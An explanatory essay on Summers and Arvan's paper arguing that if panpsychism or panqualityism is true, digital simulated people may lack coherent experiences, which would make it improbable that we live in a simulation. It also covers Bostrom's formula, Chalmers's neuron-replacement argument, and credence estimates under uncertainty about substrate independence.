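# Summers and Arvan's "Two New Doubts about Simulation Arguments"

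## The simulation argument and the assumption about consciousness behind it

*Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*, by Micah Summers and Marcus Arvan, is a philosophy paper about whether we might be living in a computer simulation, and what would follow for our beliefs if we were. The *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* published it online in May 2021 and in print in 2022 (volume 100, issue 3, pages 496–508). The argument rests on two theories of consciousness, panpsychism and panqualityism. Summers and Arvan argue that if either is true, perhaps the only way to live in a simulation is as a brain in a vat, meaning a biological brain that gets its experiences from the simulation but exists outside it. They conclude that we probably do not live in a simulation, and that if we did, we would be deeply deceived about the people and things around us.

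### Bostrom's argument

The argument that Summers and Arvan doubt comes from Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?" Bostrom begins with the claim that a civilization that lasts long enough will acquire most of the capabilities that physical law and its supplies of matter and energy allow. He first called this stage "posthuman" and later "technological maturity" (Bostrom 2009). A mature civilization could run a great many ancestor simulations, which are computer simulations of the people who lived earlier in its history, detailed enough to include their brains. Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, repeat the original estimate that such a civilization, with the resources of one planet, could simulate the whole mental history of humankind in a second, using less than a millionth of its processing power.

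What share of all people with experiences like ours would then live inside a simulation? Bostrom's answer is a formula:

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

Here f_sim is the share in question. f_P is the fraction of civilizations at our level that reach technological maturity, f_I is the fraction of mature civilizations that are interested in running ancestor simulations, and N_I is the average number of such simulations that an interested civilization runs. Bostrom doesn't state the reasoning behind the formula, but David Chalmers reconstructs it in his *Online Appendices for Reality+*, a supplement to his book on virtual worlds. Suppose an average of H people live in a civilization before it matures. Each civilization then contributes, on average, H people who live outside simulations and f_P × f_I × N_I × H who live inside them, since every simulation reproduces that whole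 early population. f_sim is the number of people inside simulations divided by the total number of people, so H cancels.

Suppose one civilization in ten matures (f_P = 0.1), one mature civilization in ten is interested in simulating its ancestors (f_I = 0.1), and each interested civilization runs a million simulations (N_I = 1,000,000). The product of these numbers is 10,000, so there are ten thousand simulated histories for every unsimulated one, and the simulated share, f_sim, is 10,000 / 10,001, or about 0.9999. For that share to fall to one half, the product would have to fall to 1. With f_P and N_I unchanged, only one mature civilization in 100,000 would be interested.

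Because N_I could be enormous, f_sim is close to 1 unless f_P or f_I is close to 0. Bostrom therefore concludes that either almost no civilizations like ours reach technological maturity, or almost none of the mature ones want to simulate their ancestors, or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation. He does not say which is true. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) still calls the argument basically sound. He gives the simulation hypothesis, the claim that we are living in a computer simulation, a "substantial probability" but declines to name a number.

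The formula has a mathematical flaw, which Bostrom and Kulczycki reported eight years later. H is an average over all civilizations, but those that run simulations may have had far smaller early populations than those that don't. For example, if there are only two civilizations, one might have 100 billion people and die out, while the other has 1 billion, matures, and runs ten simulations of its past. The formula would put the fraction of people who live in simulations at 5/6, or about 83 percent, but the actual fraction is 10 billion out of 111 billion, or about 9 percent.

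They offer two repairs. One is to assume that the early populations of civilizations that never run simulations are not astronomically larger than those of civilizations that do. A factor of a million would be acceptable, because a mature civilization could run so many simulations. The other is to count only people at our point in history rather than whole populations, such as people born about as close in time to the first one-megahertz processor as we were. A history that lasts millions of years contains no more of those people than a short one.

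Chalmers also objects that many simulations will probably be more local than a whole human history, and that plenty of people in the distant past did not have experiences much like ours. He thinks these points change the figures by only a couple of orders of magnitude, which is too little to matter when the ratio is ten thousand to one. He takes more seriously the possibility that robots outside any simulation might have experiences like ours, as might people whom a mature civilization raises on another planet to re-enact its past. If these two groups outnumber simulated people, f_sim is low for a reason other than extinction or lack of interest in running simulations.

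### From a fraction to a credence

Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle to get from the fraction of people who live in simulations to the probability that you do. If you know that a fraction x of the people with experiences like yours live in simulations, and you have no other relevant information, then your credence (your degree of confidence) that you live in one should be x. With the numbers above, that is 0.9999. The people over whom you take the fraction are your reference class. Bostrom supports the principle by arguing that if everyone in this class guessed that they belonged to an early generation, before the simulations, almost everyone would be wrong.

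Some philosophers reject the principle. In 2003, Brian Weatherson pressed the view against Bostrom that our evidence includes the things around us as well as how they look to us. If so, someone who sees a real wooden desk has evidence that a simulated counterpart lacks, and can disregard the proportion of people who are simulated. Chalmers replies with a case in which a reliable authority tells you that half the world's people, picked at random, have just unknowingly swallowed a drug that makes them hallucinate normal surroundings. If you then seem to see a cat, you should be only 50 percent confident that it is there, even if you did not in fact take the drug. His verdict seems right, and it applies fairly directly to simulations.

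Summers and Arvan do not need to settle that dispute. They deny that digital people would belong to Bostrom's reference class, people with experiences like ours, but they do not object to his choice of that class.

### The assumption

A simulated person might behave just as we do but have no conscious experiences, and so would not count in the reference class. If all simulated people were like this, the ten thousand simulated histories for each unsimulated one in the worked example would add nobody to the count, and f_sim would be 0 instead of 0.9999.

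Phenomenal consciousness is experience as it feels to the one who has it. Bostrom needs simulated brains to have it, so he assumes substrate independence, the view that the right organization produces consciousness whether it runs in neurons or in a computer. He does not defend this assumption. In the passage that Summers and Arvan quote, he mentions that others have argued for it, concedes that it is not entirely uncontroversial, and writes that "we shall take it here as given".

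Bostrom deliberately assumes only that a computer would have subjective experiences if it copied the structure of a brain's computational processes finely enough, for example down to individual synapses. This is weaker than functionalism, the theory that a mental state is nothing more than its causal role, which would directly imply substrate independence because anything that filled the role would be in the state. Bostrom's assumption leaves open whether a cruder program that merely acted like a person would feel anything. Even a dualist, who thinks consciousness is something over and above the physical, could accept it as a law of nature. Bostrom describes the assumption as quite widely accepted, which is a reason to grant it for the sake of argument but only a weak reason to believe it.

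Chalmers, who is broadly sympathetic to the argument, thinks its conclusion should include the possibility that this assumption is false. If digital people cannot be conscious, that is one more way for f_sim to be low, and he finds it arbitrary to list extinction and lack of interest in the conclusion while leaving this obstacle among the premises. In his version, we should be highly confident that either we live in a simulation, or humanlike simulated people are impossible, or they are possible but few humanlike beings outside simulations will create them. This version survives if substrate independence fails, because humanlike simulated people are then impossible in the sense that matters.

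Something similar can happen to Bostrom's version, depending on the wording. In 2011, Bostrom and Kulczycki defined an ancestor simulation as one that simulates brains in enough detail for them to have conscious experiences. If digital consciousness is impossible, nobody can run such a simulation on a computer alone. The abstract of Bostrom's 2003 paper, reproduced on his website *The Simulation Argument*, gives the middle alternative as the claim that mature civilizations are extremely unlikely to run many simulations of their history. Under the 2011 definition, that claim would then be trivially true. But in the body of the paper, the middle alternative is that f_I is close to 0, and f_I measures whether mature civilizations want to run ancestor simulations. If they want to but can't, all three alternatives could be false. Summers and Arvan use this version, and their objection has real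 force against it.

Their second doubt concerns a different claim, about what we could know if we lived in a simulation. In the film *The Matrix*, machines feed a simulated world to captive humans. Most viewers take this as mass deception, an example of what philosophers call a skeptical scenario, which seems just like ordinary life but in which a large share of our beliefs are false. Chalmers (2003) disagrees in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, an essay he wrote for the film's official website and which was reprinted in a 2005 book. He claims that people who have always lived in a simulation have largely correct beliefs about their world. On his view, the film's hero is right when he thinks he has hair, although his body outside the simulation has none.

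### Panpsychism and panqualityism

Summers and Arvan start from a standard objection to functionalism to explain why organization might not be enough for consciousness. A functional description of pain includes the tissue damage that causes it and the way it makes you pull your hand away and avoid the stove afterwards, but it leaves out how pain feels. Redness, too, seems to have a character of its own beyond its causes and effects.

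In *Panpsychism and Panprotopsychism*, Chalmers (2013) turns this kind of worry into an argument against materialism, the view that everything is fundamentally physical. The argument uses zombies, creatures physically identical to us but without consciousness. Their description seems to contain no contradiction. If whatever we can coherently conceive is possible, then a world could match ours in every physical respect and still lack consciousness, so the physical facts alone do not guarantee consciousness. Some materialists deny that zombies are really conceivable, and others deny that conceivability shows possibility.

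Adding something nonphysical to the world also creates a problem. Pains seem to make arms move, but on the usual view of physics, every physical event that has a cause has a complete physical cause, which leaves nothing for a nonphysical pain to cause. Panpsychism is an attempt to respect both arguments. It draws on Bertrand Russell's remark that we learn from physics what matter does but not what it is in itself. We learn, for example, that mass resists acceleration and attracts other masses, but not what has these powers. Panpsychists propose that what has them is a very simple kind of experience. On this view, consciousness has physical effects without breaking any physical law, because it underlies the physical causes.

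Broadly, panpsychism is the view that consciousness, or something that makes up consciousness, is a basic feature of the physical world, as mass and charge are. Chalmers uses a separate name, panprotopsychism, for views on which the basic ingredients are not themselves experiences, but Summers and Arvan treat the two together. Panpsychism does not imply that rocks think. A quark's experience, if quarks have any, would be much simpler than seeing red.

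The best-known difficulty for panpsychism is the combination problem. It is hard to see how many tiny experiences, each belonging to its own tiny subject, could add up to one person's single experience. Panqualityism posits no tiny subjects, only qualities such as redness, which it takes to be basic features of the physical world whether or not anyone experiences them. Some object that unexperienced qualities make no sense. Sam Coleman, who defends the view in *A Panqualityist Manifesto*, replies that many philosophers think the redness we see in a ripe tomato belongs to the tomato and is still there when we all close our eyes, so that nobody is experiencing it. For Coleman, an experience consists of a quality and somebody's awareness of it. Summers and Arvan describe panqualityism as a view on which greenness is in the grass, but Coleman notes that panqualityists tend to place the qualities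 we are aware of inside the head, though they need not.

Summers and Arvan also mistakenly say that Chalmers has defended panqualityism, citing his 2013 paper. Chalmers explores the view as a way out of the combination problem but concludes that it fails, because any arrangement of qualities, however complex, could seemingly exist without anyone being aware of them. Mihálik's *Panqualityism, Awareness and the Explanatory Gap* (2020) names Coleman as a defender of the view and Chalmers as a critic. Mihálik finds Chalmers's objection inconclusive but raises another. Chalmers takes panpsychism very seriously but is "by no means confident" that it is true.

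The slip does not undermine the paper's argument, since Summers and Arvan endorse neither panpsychism nor panqualityism. They argue that if either theory is true, substrate independence may well be false, and that both theories are serious enough that Bostrom may not simply assume substrate independence. They add that nobody is in a good position to say how likely any of this is. But a computer consists of the same basic matter as a brain, so if experience or redness belongs to matter as such, it is in the chips as well. To get from either theory to the failure of substrate independence, Summers and Arvan therefore need some further difference between brains and computers, and they look for it in the way each represents quantities.

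## First doubt: whether digital people would have experiences like ours

The difference that Summers and Arvan propose is that brains are analog computers, while the machines that would run ancestor simulations are digital. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Brains seem to compute in an analog way. Physical magnitudes inside them, such as the size of an electrical signal, do the representing.
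2. The qualities we experience also seem to vary by degree. Orange can be brighter or duller, and closer to red or to yellow.
3. If panpsychism or panqualityism is true, such qualities belong to the basic physical magnitudes of the world.
4. A creature may then have coherent experiences only if its brain manipulates those magnitudes, and the qualities that come with them, in the right analog way.
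5. A digital computer that simulates a brain does not do this. It encodes the magnitudes as strings of ones and zeros.
6. Digital people may therefore have no experiences, or only incoherent ones.

Summers and Arvan illustrate step 5 with a mercury thermometer. The mercury expands, and a computer can simulate that expansion without anything inside the computer expanding.

Step 4 is a large inference, and Summers and Arvan offer little support for it. They refer readers to a manuscript that Arvan was writing with the philosopher Corey Maley, which came out the following year and supplies most of the missing detail.

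### What "analog" means

Arvan and Maley (2022), in *Panpsychism and AI Consciousness*, use a definition of "analog" that goes back to David Lewis. A representation is analog if it covaries monotonically with what it represents, meaning that some physical magnitude of the representation consistently rises, or consistently falls, as the represented quantity rises. This differs from the way people often use the terms, with "analog" meaning continuous and "digital" meaning divided into steps.

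An analog device could represent the number 436 with a column of liquid 436 millimeters high, and the column would have to grow to represent 437. A digital computer represents 436 with the binary string 110110100, using nine circuit elements, five at five volts and four at zero. Each voltage stands for a single digit, and no physical magnitude in the row stands for 436. The voltages also don't increase in step with the number. When a computer counts from 511 to 512, nine ones are replaced by a one followed by nine zeros, so the count of elements at five volts falls from nine to one.

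Arvan and Maley's definition allows analog representations to change in steps. The needle of an old fuel gauge moves smoothly, and the bar on a newer gauge loses one segment at a time. Both are analog because the needle's angle or the number of segments shrinks with the fuel, whereas a gauge that displays "6.5" is digital.

### The evidence about brains

Summers and Arvan cite two works against neuroscientists' older view that a neuron's signal is all or nothing, with a spike of voltage counting as 1 and its absence as 0. In a 2020 paper on continuous neural spikes, Maley reported that spikes of different physical size can have different effects in the brain. In 2018, Chia-Chu Chiang and colleagues published an experiment on slices of the hippocampus in which slow rhythmic activity spread through the tissue without crossing synapses, the junctions through which neurons usually communicate.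 They described the mechanism as consistent with neurons affecting their neighbors through electric fields. Summers and Arvan go a little further, presenting this as a finding that neurons communicate at a distance through such fields, and results from slices of hippocampus may not hold in a working brain.

Both results suggest that graded magnitudes have effects in neural tissue, but the 2022 definition also requires the magnitudes to rise and fall with something they represent. Arvan and Maley's better examples of this are neurons in the inner ear, which fire faster as a sound gets louder, and neurons involved in vision, which fire faster as light gets brighter. They conclude that brains are at least partly analog, and they allow that brains may also use schemes that are neither analog nor digital. This seems a fair reading of the evidence, and it is enough for a modest version of step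 1.

Arvan and Maley appeal to introspection to support the further claim that consciousness depends on the analog part of neural processing. As a lamp gets brighter, the relevant neurons fire faster and the experience of brightness becomes more intense. They concede that introspection can mislead, but they think this match is suggestive.

However, step 4 does not follow from this match. A firing rate is the number of times per second that a cell containing trillions of atoms fires. Panpsychists of the relevant kind place the simplest experiences, or their precursors, at the level of properties such as charge, and an electron's charge does not increase when a sound gets louder. The increase in experienced loudness must come from how the brain arranges and combines its tiny constituents. Explaining how it does this is the combination problem, which Arvan and Maley say they cannot solve. Without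 a solution, it is hard to say why a graded firing rate should combine tiny experiences properly and a pattern of voltages in a chip should not.

### Scrambled experience

Arvan and Maley's prediction for digital minds is more specific than the one in the 2021 paper. Suppose five volts comes with an experience of red, and zero volts with an experience of green. A program uses the string 10101011111 to stand for a particular shade of blue. If eleven circuit elements hold the digits at once, the machine experiences a cluster of eight reds and three greens. If one element holds the digits in turn, the machine experiences red and green flashing on and off. Nothing looks blue in either case. Arvan and Maley call such a mind "phenomenally scrambled" and compare its experience to the static on an old television set. The mind would still behave like one of us and report seeing blue.

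More voltage levels would not help. A decimal machine could store 828 as 8, 2 and 8 volts, but the same 8 volts would represent 800 in the first position and 8 in the last. Engineers can also assign voltages to digits however they like, such as 4, -3, 1 and 200 volts for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. As a light brightened steadily from 0 to 3, the voltage would then fall before it rose. On this view, two machines running the same program with different voltages could have different experiences, and it would be a matter of luck whether an experience was coherent.

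Arvan and Maley confine this argument to constitutive micropsychism, the form of panpsychism on which our experiences consist of simpler ones at the level of fundamental particles. They say that functionalism does not clearly support the argument, since a computer could simulate whatever analog functions a brain performs. They say the same of cosmopsychism, on which the consciousness of the whole universe comes first and ours derives from it. In their 2021 paper, Summers and Arvan refer to panpsychism more generally, so the mechanism applies to fewer views than they need. Panqualityists would also have to adapt the mechanism. On their view, a voltage could have the quality of redness without anyone experiencing it, and they would still have to explain why a digital person could not be aware of such qualities in an orderly way.

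The preprint *Non-analogical panpsychism* replies to Arvan and Maley. It argues that whether a system counts as analog depends partly on its user, and describes a hypothetical user whose perception is so fine that human beings look non-analog. We would still have the same experiences. The preprint also argues that subjects construct the coherence of their own experience, so a digital architecture does not settle whether an AI could be conscious. The thought experiment works against anyone who equates analog with smooth. It is weaker against the 2022 definition, because a column of mercury rises with temperature however closely anyone looks. The point about coherence is harder to dismiss, because Arvan and Maley assume that experience must be orderly at the level of voltages to be orderly for the subject, and nobody has worked out that part of the combination problem.

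Panpsychism alone settles little about whether computers are conscious. The essay *What does panpsychism entail about AI consciousness?* argues that your confidence in panpsychism should not set a minimum for your confidence that AI systems are conscious. It shouldn't set a maximum either. Someone can believe both that every particle has some simple experience and that organization alone determines which large systems have experiences like ours.

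### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers, for example, takes panpsychism very seriously, yet in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* (2024) he favors a functionalist view of which systems are conscious. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) gives his best-known argument for substrate independence. In it he defends what he calls the principle of organizational invariance: any two systems with the same fine-grained pattern of causes and effects have the same experiences. He means this as a law of nature, so he can grant that zombies are conceivable and still deny that a silicon copy of a brain would be one.

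Suppose that the principle is false, and that a silicon copy of you would feel nothing. Surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips. Each chip takes in the electrical and chemical signals that the neuron received, processes them digitally, and sends out the signals that the neuron would have sent. Your behavior never changes, but by the end you have no experiences, so you must have lost them during the replacement.

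Your experience might have vanished at a single step. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe, because replacing one neuron, or even a few molecules, could then switch off a whole field of vivid experience. Or your experience might have faded gradually. Halfway through the replacement, at a basketball game, you would see pale pink where you used to see bright red, and hear a distant rumble instead of the crowd. But you would still say, and apparently believe, that the uniforms were dazzling and the noise deafening. You would be conscious and rational, with nothing wrong in how your mind functioned, yet mistaken about nearly everything you were experiencing. Chalmers thinks this is so implausible that we should conclude that experience does not fade.

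Perhaps you would be aware of the change but unable to say so. John Searle suggested a case like this, in which a patient who is going blind hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that a new belief or a feeling of panic would have to make some difference to how the brain works, which by hypothesis has not changed. Some blind patients do deny that they are blind, but he points out that their reasoning is impaired. He also extends the argument to machines unlike a network of chips. In this version, a tiny clerk replaces each neuron, and the clerks gradually take over one another's jobs until one clerk does all the work from written records. That is close to how an ordinary processor would simulate a brain.

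The argument is especially strong against the view that digital people would have scrambled experiences. If a digital person feels nothing, there is no subject to be mistaken. But Arvan and Maley's digital person may have experiences, and would then experience static while describing a yellow banana. Arvan and Maley might answer that static has no single subject who could be mistaken. That answer is possible once every neuron has been replaced, but it is less convincing when only a tenth have been. Chalmers's companion argument, "dancing qualia", raises the same problem. In it, surgeons give you a silicon backup for one small brain circuit and a switch between the two. If silicon changed the character of experience, flipping the switch back and forth would change your experience each time, and you would never notice.

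*How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen 2025) offers a reply that compares experience to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace it with gold, a speck at a time. At some stage there is no fact of the matter about whether it is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it is never a bronze of anyone else. Mogensen suggests that experience could work in the same way if it is a brain-wide pattern of activity in living tissue. Halfway through the surgery, it would be indeterminate whether you were having your original vivid experience or none at all, but you would not be seeing pale pink. No definitely conscious person would therefore be badly wrong about their own experience.

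This depends on a holistic view of the brain. Mogensen holds that the parts of the pattern produce experience only because they belong to the whole. He therefore has to deny the seemingly plausible claim that if surgeons started with the neurons that handle vision, the patient would hear the game but see nothing, without noticing.

For those who think there must be a sharp cutoff somewhere, he compares experience to a sentence about bright yellow socks, written over and over in ever fainter pencil. The writing fades, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until there is no sentence left. A sudden end to vivid experience might be no more mysterious than the end of that description.

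Mogensen has shown that the replacement argument is weaker than it looks, at least against someone who thinks consciousness is a biological process. It is much less clear whether his reply can help Summers and Arvan. The reply requires that there is definitely no different experience during the surgery, but a scrambled mind would have a different experience. His holism is also hard to reconcile with constitutive micropsychism, which holds that the smallest experiences are fundamental and make up the larger ones. Summers and Arvan could adopt his reply if they said that digital people have no experience beyond the separate experiences of their particles, and that only large-scale experience is holistic. They would then have to explain how holistic experience arises from the experiences of particles.

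### Timing, noise and living tissue

Other objections to digital consciousness have nothing to do with panpsychism. In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) objects to the idea of a "perfect" simulation of a brain, because timing matters in brains and a chip will never match a neuron's timing exactly. He favors a picture from the fly researcher Bruno van Swinderen, in which spikes interact with slower electrical oscillations across large parts of the brain. A neuron that fires slightly earlier or later can end up working with a different group of cells. Godfrey-Smith argues that replacing neurons with chips will change behavior too, at first by a millisecond or a millimeter, and that we then have no reason to assume experience stays the same. He also distinguishes representing a process from realizing it. A computer that rapidly writes new values into a grid of memory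 addresses represents an oscillation, but he doubts that it contains one.

Chalmers answers the point about timing by appealing to noise. Because brain activity varies randomly, any neuron could easily have fired a femtosecond later than it did, and the person would still have behaved like a human being. A simulation therefore has to be accurate only to within that random variation. The replacement argument requires only that patients go on acting normally and do not start to report that their experiences are fading, not that their behavior stay exactly the same.

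Chalmers has the stronger argument about precision, but Arvan and Maley's complaint is about digital representation, not precision. A computer could calculate a spike to a thousand decimal places and would still store the result as digits.

The disagreement about realization is closer to Summers and Arvan's doubt, and it is still open. Chalmers says that the parts of a computer really do act on one another, so the simulated oscillation is a real pattern in the machine at a certain level of abstraction. Godfrey-Smith wants a physical version of the oscillation, with the right relations between its parts. Chalmers thinks the dispute is about which level matters for consciousness, and he allows that biological views are serious possibilities. In a short rejoinder, *Simulation Scenarios* (2025), Godfrey-Smith explains that his target was the usual reasons for believing in substrate independence.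 He gives a 10 percent probability that roughly humanlike experience is possible in a pure sim, a person whose brain is itself part of the simulation.

Recent work on AI has made these questions more prominent. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, doubts that computation is sufficient for consciousness and suggests conscious machines may have to be closer to living systems than conventional digital computers are. Campero and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that someone can think consciousness is a kind of computation and still deny that digital machines can be conscious, if the computation has to be analog or hybrid. Arvan and Maley mention this position but see no clear reason to hold it unless one accepts panpsychism. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, is skeptical of the whole field and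 thinks the experts do not know whether AI systems would be conscious.

### Whether physics itself is digital

Summers and Arvan consider one more objection, that the physical world might be fundamentally digital. Quantum mechanics treats particles and forces as coming in discrete units, while relativity treats space-time as continuous. Some attempts to reconcile them would make gravity or space-time discrete as well. One posits gravitons, particles that carry gravity. Another, the holographic principle, derives space-time from quantized information at the edge of the observable universe. If the world is digital, the objection goes, then our own brains run on digital foundations, and our own case proves that digital systems can have coherent experiences.

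Summers and Arvan reply that no experiment has detected gravitons or confirmed the holographic principle, and that it is unclear whether any could. They add that even if the world around us proved to be digital, our consciousness might still be analog and connected to it from outside. But this second reply supposes that we may already be connected to a digital simulation, which they want to show is improbable.

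The 2022 definition provides a better answer because it allows analog magnitudes to come in steps, so being discrete is not the same as being digital. Even if electric charge comes in units and space in tiny cells, a brain could still use more of one thing to represent more of another, as the segmented fuel gauge does. The discovery of gravitons would therefore not undermine step 1. Physicists would have to find that nature stores its magnitudes as strings of digits to do that.

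That would be the case if our universe were running on a digital computer. We can't use neuroscience to find out whether it is, because scientists inside such a simulation would examine simulated brains and find the same graded spikes and firing rates that our scientists have found. Their only evidence that they were not digital would be that their experience was coherent, and this would be evidence only to someone who already accepted that digital minds are blank or scrambled.

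Under this definition, the obstacle to digital consciousness is also narrower than it first appeared. A machine made entirely of on-off switches could count as analog if it represented brightness by the number of switches that were on. This might not bring the right qualities together, but it would remove the mismatch that Arvan and Maley describe. It would also take many more switches, since the fuel-gauge method needs 511 switches to store any number up to 511, while binary needs only nine.

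## From brains in vats to a low probability that we are simulated

Even if digital people have no experiences, or only scrambled ones, we could still be living in a simulation, because an advanced civilization might simulate its ancestors on analog machines or connect living brains to a digital world. Summers and Arvan argue that such analog machines are probably not feasible, and that few civilizations would take the trouble to connect brains to a digital world.

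### Analog ancestor simulations

Summers and Arvan begin by noting that engineers have largely replaced analog computers with digital ones, which are smaller, cheaper and more precise. Hybrid machines seem to have some advantages over purely digital ones, but it is unclear whether anyone could build a fully analog simulation of human history, or why they would.

Existing analog computers also work with only a few physical quantities: direct and alternating voltage, frequency and phase. The particles in a brain have mass and spin as well, and nuclear forces act on them. If panpsychism or panqualityism is true, any of this might matter to what we experience, so the only analog device that reproduces our experiences might be an actual brain. Summers and Arvan add that scientists may never understand how experience relates to physics well enough to design another device that does so.

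The history of computing is weak evidence about what a technologically mature civilization could build. The point about mass and spin also proves less than it seems to, because the parts of an analog computer have mass and spin too. These properties would distinguish brains from computers only if brains used them in some special way, and Summers and Arvan say that we do not know how far they do. The worry about understanding is the best of the three, because without a theory of which physical details matter to consciousness, the only safe course would be to copy all of them, and the result would be a brain. But nobody needs a theory of consciousness to grow a brain, so the civilization could still use vats.

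Brains in vats are much slower than the computers in Bostrom's estimate, because a living brain takes seventy years to experience seventy years of life. But a hundred billion human brains, around one for each person who has ever lived, would weigh about 140 million tonnes and use about two trillion watts, roughly a tenth of the power that humanity uses today. Even if the vats and computers needed many times more resources than the brains, a mature civilization could supply them, so the argument has to rest on what such a civilization would want.

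### Who would want a life like ours?

Summers and Arvan give several reasons to think that hardly anyone would live as a brain in a vat in a simulated world like ours. A civilization that survives long enough to mature has probably made its own world a better place to live than ours. People who enter virtual worlds for fun mostly want magic, superpowers and a chance to be heroes, while our lives contain a lot of boredom, illness and grief. A player can safely quit a bad video game, but the only evident way out of our world is death. A civilization that had made enough moral progress to avoid destroying itself would also be unlikely to enslave huge numbers of people in vats. Summers and Arvan concede that some people might want to live as their ancestors did, and that mass enslavement is conceivable, but they think neither is likely on a large scale.

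The points about fantasy and quitting apply only to people who choose to enter. Even they might agree to forget their home for one lifetime and wake up when it ended, and from the inside their lives could look just like ours. Brains grown in vats would not have chosen to enter, so their numbers would depend on their makers' morals. Our own history gives only mixed support for the idea that technical and moral progress always go together.

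Peter Godfrey-Smith has also asked why anyone would create so many simulations. Chalmers replies that people would do it for the reasons they run simulations now, such as science, engineering and prediction. For example, simulating many universes with different laws would help scientists learn what kinds of universe are possible. He concedes that ethical concerns, expense or lack of interest might outweigh these motives.

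This is a reasonable answer about pure sims, but it does much less to show that anyone would make biosims, Chalmers's term for brains in vats. He expects pure sims to be easier to make in large numbers. If digital people behave as we do but feel nothing, a historian can simulate a war with them to learn how it might have gone, without making anyone suffer. Only someone who cared about the experiences themselves would need living brains. So Summers and Arvan are probably right that, if digital people have no experiences, very few ancestor simulations would have brains attached.

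It does not follow that we are unlikely to be brains in vats. That probability depends on how the number of vat lives compares with the number of unsimulated lives, not with the number of simulations. The worked example at the start had ten thousand simulated histories for every unsimulated one. If one in ten thousand of those simulations used living brains, there would be as many people in vats as unsimulated people, and the chance of being in a vat would be 50 percent.

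Nobody knows the real numbers. Purely as an illustration, suppose again that one civilization in ten matures and that one mature civilization in ten is interested. Suppose also that each interested civilization creates, on average, half as many vat lives like ours as there were people in its early history. Bostrom's formula then gives

f_sim = (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 + 1) = 0.005 / 1.005,

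or about 0.5 percent. To bring this up to 50 percent, each interested civilization would have to create a hundred full populations in vats instead of half of one.

### Huemer's argument against vats

Summers and Arvan call the probability "immeasurably small", which is much lower than half a percent. They cite *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories* (2016), where Huemer argues that we are almost certainly not brains in vats. He is responding to a skeptic who thinks that our experience is no evidence against the vat theory, because scientists with a good enough computer could produce any experience.

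Huemer replies that this flexibility makes it a bad theory. If all you know is that scientists are stimulating a brain, you can predict almost nothing about what it will experience. He had a computer randomly color a grid of a million pixels two hundred times, and every picture looked like static. Almost all possible sequences of experience would be just as meaningless.

The skeptic can object that scientists would not choose experiences at random. But Huemer thinks that most purposes they might have would not lead to a life like ours either. For example, they might want to give the brain pleasure, make it laugh, teach it virtue, or show it their own future. They would also need equipment with no noticeable delays and a vast program with no visible bugs.

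We cannot help the vat theory by adding that the scientists want to simulate an ordinary life and are able to. If only one vat in a thousand would contain such a life, the more specific theory starts out a thousand times less probable than the general one. The theory that we perceive a real world has no similar problem. It requires lasting objects that obey laws, but so does the vat theory, since the vat, the computer and the scientists are such objects. If such objects exist, people who perceive them will have orderly experiences.

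Huemer's argument seems to me a good reply to someone who offers the vat as a mere possibility. It is less effective against the simulation argument, which gives a reason to expect many simulated lives and counts only the people whose experiences are like ours. Huemer's argument concerns the share of vats that contain ordinary lives, but we also need to know how many vats there are. If one vat in a thousand contains an ordinary life, but there are a million vats for every unsimulated person, then vat lives like ours outnumber unsimulated lives by a thousand to one.

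Huemer allows that a theory which could explain only experiences like ours would deserve to be taken seriously, as Copernicus's theory did. The idea that a civilization is re-creating its own past partly meets this standard, because it leads us to expect ordinary historical lives rather than static. The rest of Huemer's case is mainly his list of other things the scientists might want, which is much the same as the argument about motives. Citing him therefore does little to lower the probability below whatever that argument supports.

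### Simulations as explanations of physics

Some writers instead believe in a simulation because they think it would explain strange features of physics. Arvan has defended such a theory since 2013. In *The P2P Simulation Hypothesis and Meta-Problem of Everything*, he compares our world to a peer-to-peer video game, in which each player's computer runs its own copy of the game world and no central server holds an official version.

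The copies differ slightly, so an object in the game has no single exact position, although each player always sees it in a definite place. Arvan likens this to quantum mechanics, where a particle has no definite position until someone measures it. The network also has no master clock, which he compares to the way time in relativity depends on the observer. Its limited bandwidth would set a maximum speed for information, as the speed of light does in our world. He also finds a parallel for measurements that seem to affect the past. In the game *Halo 3*, two players could each kill the other first on their own machines, and the network resolved the conflict by killing both.

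These are resemblances rather than derivations, and at least one of them fails. Arvan treats the height of a particle's wave at some point as the number of computers that place the particle there. Quantum waves can cancel each other out, but numbers of computers can't, because they are never negative.

On this hypothesis, a mind is one of the processors that run the game, so it is outside the simulated world, as a brain in a vat would be. The doubt about pure sims therefore does not apply directly. Summers and Arvan instead use their argument about motives, on which brains in vats would more likely experience a world with magic than one with relativity. They also suggest a simpler hypothesis, that we live in an unsimulated world that works like a simulation. I find this the better objection, because a peer-to-peer structure would explain just as much about physics if nobody had built it.

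### Being unsure about substrate independence

The 0.5 percent figure is based on the assumption that substrate independence is false. Summers and Arvan do not claim to know that it is, so we also need to ask what someone who is unsure should believe. In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers shows that the indifference principle covers this case: your credence that you are simulated should equal the fraction of people you expect to be simulated, averaged over the possibilities.

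As a further illustration, suppose you think there is a 50 percent chance that substrate independence is true. If it is, use the original worked example, where the fraction is 0.9999. If it isn't, use 0.005, the figure for vats. Then

0.5 × 0.9999 + 0.5 × 0.005 ≈ 0.50.

So you should be about 50 percent confident that you live in a simulation. If your credence in substrate independence is only 10 percent, you should still be about 10 percent confident that you live in one. To get below 1 percent, you would have to be more than 99 percent sure that substrate independence is false.

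Someone whose doubts come only from panpsychism and panqualityism may be far from that. If you give the two theories a combined probability of 20 percent, and think that if one of them is true there is an even chance that digital people would lack experiences like ours, then substrate independence has only a 10 percent chance of failing in this way. The probability that you are simulated would be about 90 percent. These figures treat it as known that one civilization in ten matures and that one in ten of those is interested. Doubts about that would lower them, but Bostrom's first two alternatives already cover those doubts.

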